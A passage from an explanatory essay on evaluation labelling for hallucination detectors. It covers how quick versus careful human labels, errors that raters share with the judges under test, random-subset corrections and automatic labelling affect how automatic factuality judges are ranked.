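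A similar tradeoff applies to the number of raters per item. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared taking a majority vote of several labels per item with collecting one label each on more items. They proved that with a large enough fixed budget of labels, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better of two judges. In the three-minute example, if the majority of three raters is wrong 15% of the time and the raters err independently, each rater is wrong about 24% of the time. Using one rater per item would triple the set to about 6,670 items and raise the ratio from 2.7 to 3.2, even though the labels would be much less accurate.

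The theorem is about the number of raters per item, but the trade-off for minutes per rater is similar. The advantage of quick labels also depends on their error rate. In the table, the ten-minute budget would do better if more than about 20% of the hurried labels were wrong.

Dorner and Hardt list several exceptions. One is when unlabelled items are expensive, because a large set then costs a lot before anyone has checked it. The extras in the earlier table have a similar effect. They change the ratios to 1.6, 1.6 and 1.1, so three minutes is no longer better than ten. Another exception is when a team wants to know a judge's accuracy and not just its rank. The quick labels put the better judge's accuracy at 78% instead of 90%, and buying more of them won't bring the estimate closer to 90%.

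### When raters and judges make the same mistakes

The case for quick labels depends most on label errors being independent of the judges' errors. Suppose the 85% judge is wrong on exactly the 15% of items that hurried raters mislabel, perhaps because both pass any claim that sounds confident and matches the first search result. This judge then agrees with every label, while the 90% judge, whose errors are independent, scores 78%. A larger set would only make the team more certain that the worse judge is better, so the risk of shared errors is the main reason to pay for more time.

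Much less overlap is enough to reverse the ranking. With 15% of labels wrong, the 85% judge scores higher once it makes the raters' mistake on more than 27% of the mislabelled items, compared with the 15% expected by chance. If only 5% of labels are wrong, the overlap has to exceed 60%. At 2%, even complete overlap can't reverse the ranking. The better judge stays ahead on average, whatever the pattern of mistakes, if the share of wrong labels is less than half the true gap between the judges, here 2.5%.

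*Don’t Label Twice* gives a formula for the general case. Only the items that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Let A be the share of items that only the better judge gets right, and B the share that only the worse judge gets right. Let q₁ and q₂ be the accuracy of the labels on those two groups of items. The expected gap is then

(2q₁ − 1)A − (2q₂ − 1)B

If the labels are less accurate where the better judge is right, the result can be negative.

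This can happen even if raters and judges aren't fooled by the same sentences. Hurried raters tend to miss errors more often than they raise false alarms, so scoring judges against their labels favours any judge that rarely flags anything. In the earlier set of 1,000 claims, rater A catches 60 of the 100 false claims and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 true ones. A useless judge that passes every claim is right 90% of the time and agrees with this rater on 89.5% of claims. A good judge that catches 90% of the errors and flags 5% of the true claims is right 94.5% of the time, but agrees with the rater on only about 87% of claims, even when its mistakes are independent of the rater's among both the true and the false claims. In the formula, the labels are 60% accurate on the false claims that only the good judge gets right, but 95% accurate on the true claims that only the useless judge gets right.

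The team would therefore choose the useless judge if it compared overall agreement, which is another reason to report detection and false alarm rates separately.

### Evidence that mistakes overlap

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested how wrong labels affect the scores of automatic judges. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, contains model answers based on long source passages, and the judges had to decide whether each answer was faithful to its source. The researchers first scored the judges against the final human labels, then against versions of those labels with errors added.

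Flipping 15% of the labels at random lowered the score of a simple language-model judge from 74.9% to 66.4%, close to the 67.4% that the formula for independent errors predicts. Two other judges based on the same prompt also scored within about a point of the prediction.

Labels made by a language model, which were about 75% accurate, gave a very different result. A judge that used the same prompt plus a few worked examples scored 93.0% against these labels but 73.8% against the human labels. SelfCheckGPT, a method that looks for inconsistencies between several generated answers, scored 74.7% against the model-made labels and 75.7% against the human labels. Using the model-made labels turned SelfCheckGPT's two-point lead into an 18-point deficit, because those labels contained the same kinds of mistakes that the judge made.

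Human mistakes overlapped with the judges' mistakes too, though less. In another version, the researchers replaced 15% of the final labels with wrong ones that individual annotators had actually given. The simple judge then scored 72.4%, above the 67.4% expected if the errors were independent. This implies it was wrong on about 42% of the mislabelled answers, compared with 25% of all answers. The two related judges benefited about as much, so the order of the three didn't change. These annotators weren't working under different time limits, so the experiment can't show whether more time would have reduced the overlap.

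Correcting labels can also change model rankings considerably. In the relabelling project described earlier, Nahum and colleagues found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels in samples from four existing datasets. They scored nine models against both the original and the corrected labels. With the corrected labels, DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on examples from the same datasets, fell from second place to eighth, while GPT-4 rose from third to first. DeBERTa-v3 may have learned to repeat mistakes in the original labels.

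But the correction favoured the language models, because the experts rechecked only items on which a group of language models disagreed with the original label. The experts could correct labels that had counted against those models, but could not find mistakes that the models and the original raters shared. Some of the change in ranking may therefore come from how the researchers chose which labels to check.

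### A careful check on a random subset

A team can combine the two kinds of label by having raters check everything quickly, then having others check a random subset carefully. The careful checks show how far the quick labels distort each judge's score, and the team can subtract that distortion:

corrected accuracy = Q + (c − q)

Q is the judge's agreement with the quick labels on all items. On the random subset, c is its agreement with the careful labels and q is its agreement with the quick ones. In the example of shared mistakes, the 85% judge agrees with all the quick labels but with only about 85% of the careful labels in the subset, so its corrected score is about 85%. The correction raises the other judge's score from 78% to about 90%. The method works even if the errors aren't independent, as long as the subset is random and the careful labels are accurate.

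The correction is imprecise when the subset is small. Carefully checking 150 items costs $6,750 at $45 each, and the resulting correction to the 85% judge's score has a standard error of about three points. That is precise enough to detect a 15-point distortion, but not to tell whether a five-point gap is real.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how large a share of items should get the expensive check. If cheap labels cost C₁ and expensive ones C₂, the best share is

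√[(C₁ / C₂) × M / (V − M)]

Here V is the variance of the quantity the expensive labels measure, and M is the average squared error of the cheap labels. The formula applies only if M is below VC₂ / (C₁ + C₂). Otherwise the cheap labels add more noise than information, and the team should buy only expensive ones.

This condition can rule out quick labels even when most of them are correct. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, V is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If 15% of the quick labels are wrong, M is 0.15, so they don't help estimate that judge's accuracy. If 5% are wrong, M is 0.05, and under the formula, about 35% of items should get a careful check when it costs ten times as much as a quick one. Even then, a $10,000 budget gives a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.0 if it buys only careful labels. Carefully checking a random subset is therefore a good way to find out whether quick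 labels are misleading, but it saves little money unless those labels are already fairly accurate.

More elaborate statistical methods may extract more information from the same labels. In *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels*, Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg (2026) use a statistical model to estimate accuracy from expert and crowd labels together. They report less bias than with crowd labels alone and less random variation than with expert labels alone, and have used the method to measure models at Meta.

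### Extra time where verdicts disagree

Using careful checks only on disputed items is more efficient for some purposes. To compare two judges, a team needs labels only for the items on which they disagree, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. The 90% and 85% judges disagree on 22% of items if their errors are independent, so the 220 careful labels that $10,000 buys would cover all the disagreements in a set of about 1,000 items. This raises the ratio of the gap to its standard error from 1.5 to about 3.3. Quick labels would still do better if their errors were independent, but the careful ones are precise enough and much less vulnerable to shared mistakes.

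Selecting only the items these two judges dispute makes their individual scores misleading as measures of overall accuracy, though it doesn't bias the difference between them. On those items, the 90% judge is right 61% of the time and the 85% judge 39%. A third judge with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors would still score 80% and look better than both, because its mistakes didn't affect which items were selected.

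Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) chose items for *FaithBench* in a similar way to make the best use of their annotators' time. They looked for model-written summaries on which five automatic detectors disagreed about whether the summary was faithful to its source. The final set has 750 summaries, ten for each of 75 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, marked the doubtful words and explained their reasons. At least two people judged each summary independently, then discussed their disagreements. The items were difficult enough that agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as zero.

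Most of the detectors tested on FaithBench did little better than guessing, and the best reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) of 62%. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings hold only for the difficult summaries in the benchmark. None of the three highest-scoring methods was among the five detectors used to choose those summaries, the pattern selection bias would produce. But the three may also be better detectors, and two of them use GPT-4o, a model that did help choose the summaries.

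Rechecking only disputed labels also misses mistakes that annotators share. In the first round of labelling for TRIVIA+, two annotators judged each sentence, and two more, then another two, were added only if they disagreed. In training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If the same rates held in the actual labelling, about one in nine agreed labels was wrong and was never rechecked.

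In DeepFact, experts first labelled the claims alone, then reviewed the cases where an AI checker disagreed with the current label. They repeated the review with two stronger checkers. The experts worked on 621 test claims in the first pass and 361, 247 and 182 in the three reviews, which together took only about a third of their time. On hidden claims with known answers, label accuracy rose from 60.8% to 90.9%.

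The starting figure is less bad than it looks, because about four-fifths of the hidden claims were false and flagging every claim would have beaten the experts. It still means they missed many planted errors, even though their full pay depended on passing this test. The improvement came from better AI evidence as well as extra time, so it doesn't show what the experts would have achieved with a longer first pass.

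Experts and the AI checker were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims in the first review. When the checker agrees with a wrong label, nobody has a reason to reopen it, though a stronger checker may give one later. Huang and colleagues tried reviewing only a random share of the disputes in each round. Reviewing three-quarters of them gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, almost as high as reviewing all of them, while reviewing a quarter gave 76.2%.

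Rechecking a random sample of undisputed items as well as the disputed ones, with a known probability of selection, makes it possible to estimate how many mistakes the raters share. Suppose raters quickly label 1,000 items and disagree on 200. A careful rater rechecks all 200, plus a random 80 of the other 800, and finds 60 wrong labels among the disputed items and four among the rest. Because only one in ten undisputed items was rechecked, those four represent an estimated 40 wrong labels, which brings the estimated total to 100. The estimate of 40 is rough, with a standard error of about 20, but it is much better than assuming that every undisputed label is correct. At $30 an hour, the quick pass costs $4,500, and the 280 rechecks, at 30 minutes each, cost another $4,200.

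Omitting these weights can make the results too high or too low. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a human check of 300 claims, half of which an automatic judge had called supported and half unsupported. Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the judge's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The unweighted average is 81%, but in a set where the judge calls 90% of claims supported, the same rates would make it right about 94% of the time.

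The weights become harder to calculate when each decision to seek another label depends on the labels already collected. *Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* provides a method for deciding when to call in an expert and an estimator that accounts for those decisions. A team without such a method should at least record why each item got extra time and keep a purely random sample for measuring accuracy.

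### Replacing human labels with automatic ones

Automatic labels cost so little that a team may wonder whether to pay for human time at all. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) compared its automatic judge, SAFE, with existing crowd labels. SAFE splits an answer into separate facts and checks each one with Google searches. It cost $0.19 per answer, while the crowd labels cost $4. The two agreed on 72% of the facts. The researchers checked 100 of the disputed facts themselves and found that SAFE was right in 76 cases and the crowd in 19.

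SAFE and the crowd disagreed on 28% of facts, so that result suggests that about a fifth of all the crowd labels were wrong. The estimate leaves out any mistakes they shared, because all 100 facts were ones they disagreed on.

More recent figures show similar savings. For *MUCH*, automatic labelling cost about $50, while labelling the full set by hand would have taken about 100 hours, or $3,000 at $30 an hour. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports spending $535 on GPT-4o labels that mark the wrong words in answers. It estimates that human labels for the question-answering part of an earlier dataset, RAGTruth, cost about $3,000, with two raters per answer at $25 an hour each. Its dataset and RAGTruth differ in size and content, so these two totals don't show the price difference for the same work.

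The difference in cost between automated and human checking is smaller for harder claims. The DeepFact checker reads many documents for each claim and costs $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, compared with roughly $13 for the human work behind each label. Checking claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 but reduces accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. SAFE, which relies on short search extracts, scored 55.9% on the same claims.

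That comparison probably makes the DeepFact checker look better than it is, because experts had revised the labels after reading its verdicts and reasons. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can gradually fit labels to the reasoning of the models that propose the updates. They plan a new expert review once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

In *GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), people looked for errors in model-written summaries of news articles. They found 62.2% of the wrong words unaided and 79.4% when a tool suggested corrections and highlighted the evidence. A team could use such a tool to get the same benefit without giving raters more time. But if the tool and the judge under test use the same model, the labels may again share the judge's mistakes.
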